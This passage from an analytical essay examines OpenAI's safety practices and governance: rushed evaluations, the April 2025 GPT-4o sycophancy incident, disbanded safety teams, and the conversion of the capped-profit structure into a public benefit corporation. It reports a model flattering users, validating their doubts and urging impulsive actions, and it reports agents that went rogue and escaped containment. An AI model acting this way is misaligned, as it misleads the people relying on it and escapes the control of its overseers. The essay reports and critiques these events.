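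Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were content. Kahn's sources asked to remain anonymous partly because they feared losing their equity.

### Mistakes in public

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster successor to GPT-4, in the same week that Sutskever and Leike resigned. Grassley (2024), a senator's letter to Altman, cited a Washington Post report in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" and "skirted" safety protocols for the launch. According to the Post, the company fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. An employee involved thought a week was enough time but that this was a bad way to run the tests, and OpenAI denied cutting corners. GPT-4o was a smaller advance than GPT-4, so it arguably needed less testing, but OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date before they had the test results.

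GPT-4o also became the clearest test of Altman's case for early release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, and it became sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI explained in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

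The update had looked fine in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' concerns, and it had no test for sycophancy before deployment. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

This partly supports Altman. Users noticed the fault within days, and OpenAI quickly reversed the change and published a useful account of the cause. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block future launches even when the metrics were good.

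But the stakes were no longer low. OpenAI admitted that the model had validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that many people now relied on ChatGPT for personal advice. Altman had told Fridman that the outside world finds things OpenAI "could have never done internally", yet OpenAI's own testers had sensed this problem before the launch. Two years earlier, OpenAI had named sycophancy in a footnote to the GPT-4 system card and warned that it can worsen as models grow. Users suffered the effects of a release that mainly exposed a gap in OpenAI's testing.

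### Safety under competition

In August 2024 Altman said that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model. Kwon told lawmakers that a new safety and security committee was reviewing the company's processes, NDTV reported. By 2025, however, OpenAI was testing more models in less time. The Financial Times reported that April that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate some of the newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is plausible for routine checks but less convincing for dangers that people find only by working with a model for a long time.

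The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The revision said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Those conditions are serious, and the clause doesn't commit OpenAI to adjusting anything. Still, it is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement to Fridman that "we just aren't going to do that" when discussing rivals' shortcuts.

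OpenAI also kept closing safety teams. In September 2024 Altman set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Musk had once called Achiam a jackass for questioning the safety of Musk's AI plans, and Achiam's colleagues had given him a trophy inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety". OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 and made Achiam its chief futurist. He had left by July, according to 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026). Reassigned researchers can continue their work elsewhere in a company, but they no longer have their own budget or a leader who can defend it.

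Critics also point to a change in OpenAI's tax filings. Its filings for the years through 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the filing for 2024 omitted "safely". This is weaker evidence than the closed teams, because OpenAI's 2018 charter had already stated the mission without that word.

More serious trouble followed in 2026, after OpenAI's models had become agents that can act on computer systems. That September, Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about reports of its agents going rogue and asked it to list every incident in which they had escaped containment (Blumenthal, 2026). He quoted an employee who had told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If the employee was right, OpenAI was learning from some of its failures without giving society the chance to adapt to them. Altman had presented that chance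 to adapt as half the purpose of early release.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). That October, OpenAI also defended its firing of several safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust. The researchers said their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). Outsiders can't easily tell who was right about the firings. Departures alone don't show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors, since safety researchers quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*).

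Departures and closed teams are also only indirect evidence about the models. Even a falling rate of misbehavior would not show that alignment was keeping pace with capability, because the expected harm also depends on how often people use a model and how much damage each failure does. An agent that fails can break into a computer system, which can do more damage than the bad text that made up most of GPT-4's failures. If the rate of misbehavior fell tenfold while the damage from each failure rose a hundredfold, the same amount of use would do ten times as much harm.

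## What became of the limit on investors' profits

Altman told Fridman that OpenAI could resist commercial pressure partly because it limited what its investors could earn. He said it had failed to raise enough money as a charity, so it needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that OpenAI's unusual structure gave it no incentive "to capture unlimited value", and that he worried about people who had one.

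The argument for the limit mainly concerns extreme outcomes. Owners who keep every extra dollar always have a financial reason to push further, even when the next step is dangerous. A limit removes that reason once their returns reach it.

### How the cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could share in its profits, but they all signed agreements that OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

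The first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who was then on OpenAI's board. Their returns stopped at 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit owned everything above that. Suppose one of them invested $10 million in a stake that would be worth $3 billion without a cap, or 300 times the investment:

| Cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
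|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 20-fold | $200 million | $2.8 billion |
| None | $3 billion | Nothing |

If the stake were worth only $500 million, an investor with a 100-fold cap would keep all of it. A cap that high does not reduce the ordinary desire for profit until returns become enormous.

Altman told Fridman that the cap was "much, much lower" for new investors. OpenAI did not publish the later caps, but according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, it negotiated a cap with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". His remark to Fridman was therefore probably accurate.

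The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. This would have weakened them a great deal, because a cap that keeps rising limits the speed of investors' gains more than their eventual size. With compounding, a 20-fold cap would pass 100-fold within nine years and 300-fold within fifteen, at which point the nonprofit would get nothing from the $3 billion stake.

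### What Microsoft accepted

Microsoft did not take part in the first round. It invested in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing any technology "short of A.G.I.", according to Fortune (2019). Brockman said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license what it built. Microsoft later had a claim to reportedly about 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder.

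Fridman asked whether such a large company put pressure on OpenAI to make a lot of money. Altman replied that Microsoft, unlike other companies he had approached, understood why OpenAI needed "all the weird control provisions we have" and its special treatment of AGI. He didn't list the provisions. (If Amodei's notes about a merger veto are right, at least one of them favored Microsoft.)

Denying Microsoft rights to AGI was arguably a stronger safeguard than the profit cap. The cap affected only how the money was divided after OpenAI had made it. The exclusion let the nonprofit decide not to sell AGI, or hand it to a government, without breaking a promise to its largest investor.

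### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The new company would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would own some of the company's shares and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

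OpenAI's reasons were mostly about money. In a court filing, it argued that competitors could offer investors and employees ordinary shares, while few people understood OpenAI's profit caps. Some recent investors had also insisted on the right to withhold promised funds, or take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure.

In April 2025 an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal authority over OpenAI as a charity, to stop the plan. The signers included former OpenAI employees, law professors, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The letter uses Altman's own words as evidence. Its account of the 2019 structure begins with his line about the benefits of capitalism, for which footnote 31 cites the Fridman interview at 1:14:41.

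They relied even more on his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than two months after the podcast came out. Altman had told the senators that OpenAI's structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission. He said the nonprofit fully controlled the business, its directors had a legal duty to the mission, and most of them were independent. He also said that "binding legal commitments" capped profits and that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI. The signers asked what had happened by September 2024 to turn these safeguards into obstacles.

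Their best argument was that the plan would have let OpenAI keep the wording of its mission while leaving nobody but its investors able to enforce it. An attorney general can enforce the duty that a charity's directors owe to the public, but the directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public no such duty, and only shareholders can sue them for neglecting the stated benefit.

The signers also compared the plan to a nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The comparison assumes that the nonprofit's control was worth something in practice, which was open to doubt after November 2023. The signers anticipated this objection and replied that if OpenAI was breaking its commitments, the remedy was to enforce them.

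They also noticed that investors wanted simpler shares, but OpenAI had never explained why this required ending the nonprofit's control, since it could remove the profit caps and leave the nonprofit in control.

### Keeping control, dropping the cap

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would control the new corporation after all, but that investors and employees would now hold ordinary stock with no cap on their profits. OpenAI said it had listened to civic leaders and talked with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice gave the attorneys general more of the credit, saying in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI changed its plan after their "engagement and prompting".

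Altman told employees that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to supply AI as widely as people wanted it. Fortune (2025) quoted him saying that demand was much greater than the company had expected. The need for capital is a serious reason to change the limit on profits, and it had also led OpenAI to adopt the capped-profit compromise in 2019.

His other reason is weaker. Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did with many great AGI companies. This has some merit because competition pushes prices down and makes any one company less likely to collect most of the value of AGI. A capped company may also struggle to raise money when it competes with uncapped ones for investors.

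But Altman already expected competition in March 2023. He told Fridman that there would be "many AGIs in the world" and that this was good. In the same answer, he praised OpenAI for lacking the incentive to capture unlimited value. He worried about companies without a profit cap because he expected some of them to build AGI. By 2025 there were more such companies, and OpenAI proposed removing its own cap.

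The investors' behavior also counts against the argument. If competition made returns above the caps unlikely, investors would gain little from removing them. Yet some investors made their money conditional on the removal, according to reports that the open letter cites. They may have disliked an unfamiliar contract, as OpenAI suggested. But recent investors also had a good financial reason to want the cap gone, because a cap at a single-digit multiple of their investment can limit returns even if the company is very successful without dominating the world.

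### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) lets the Foundation keep control through Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken that right. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

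The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings but not vote. The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

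In November 2025 four people behind the open letter gave a milder verdict. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Their comparison comes down to this:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
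| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Mission ahead of profit | On every decision | No | On safety and security only |
| Profits above the caps | Go to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No caps |
| Nonprofit's own stake | About 2% | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No right | No separate right |

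The authors doubted that the new controls would work well in practice, because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. These directors would have to protect shareholders' interests in one role and, if necessary, override them in the other. The rule on safety also leaves out decisions such as lobbying, where profit and the mission can conflict just as much. The full scope of the safety committee's powers depends on a document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published.

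They most regretted that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer end at AGI. With that change, OpenAI gave up the provision that had most distinguished Microsoft from an ordinary investor.

#### What the nonprofit got for the caps

Whether the Foundation got a good deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let C be the most that all the capped investors and employees could have received between them, and V the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for its owners. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received V − C once V exceeded C. With a 26% stake, it receives 0.26V. The new arrangement is better for it as long as

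0.26V > V − C, or V < C / 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

If C were $1 trillion, for example, and OpenAI produced $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps and would now receive $312 billion. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion and would now receive $2.6 trillion.

This calculation leaves out the nonprofit's small earlier stake, any dilution from new shares, and the warrant, which gives the Foundation more stock if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the warrant or the old caps, so nobody outside the company can do the full calculation. If the caps were going to rise by 20% a year, the old claim was also worth less than calculated here.

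The nonprofit exchanged a claim that paid off mainly if OpenAI became extremely valuable for one that pays off in ordinary success. This may be a sensible trade for a charity that plans to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). But it gives the public a much smaller share if OpenAI does become extremely valuable, which is the outcome Altman had said the cap was for.

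According to the November statement, the warrant's deadline also gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed. The old structure let the nonprofit gain from OpenAI's success too, but without a 15-year deadline.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in federal court in 2024 over OpenAI's whole development from a charity into a very large business. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had brought his claims too late.

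The legal deadline for suing generally runs from when a person knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. A claim that misses it fails whether or not it is true. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed the charity, and neither side can fairly cite the verdict on that question. OpenAI kept its new structure, and the attorneys general kept their power to enforce the conditions they had attached to it.

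### Who owns and controls OpenAI now

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth about $140 billion and its rights to further shares about $27 billion. The New York Times reported that these holdings made it the largest charity in the United States, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, although it had held the new shares for only two months of that year.

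In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed papers for a possible stock market listing but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A listing may soon bring in many more shareholders, which would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake, but the Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares and doesn't depend on that percentage.

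As of December 2026, the Foundation can still appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and replace them at any time. *Our structure* does not specify who can dismiss the chief executive, but under Delaware law a company's board ordinarily can. If the company's directors refused to dismiss Altman, the Foundation's board could replace them. The overlap between the two boards weakens this safeguard. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, joined the company's board at the restructuring, though the agreement required one of the seven to leave the company's board within a year.

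Shareholders can also now remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, which they could not do in 2023. If votes follow the ownership at closing and the Foundation objects, removal would need the support of about 90% of the other shares, including Microsoft's. Shareholders are unlikely to use this power often, but directors would know about it when considering whether to dismiss a successful chief executive.

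The restructuring did little to reduce the pressures that reversed Altman's firing in 2023. Employees can still leave together, and Microsoft can still hire them. The returns on employees' stock are also no longer capped, so employees have more to lose if a dismissal damages the company.
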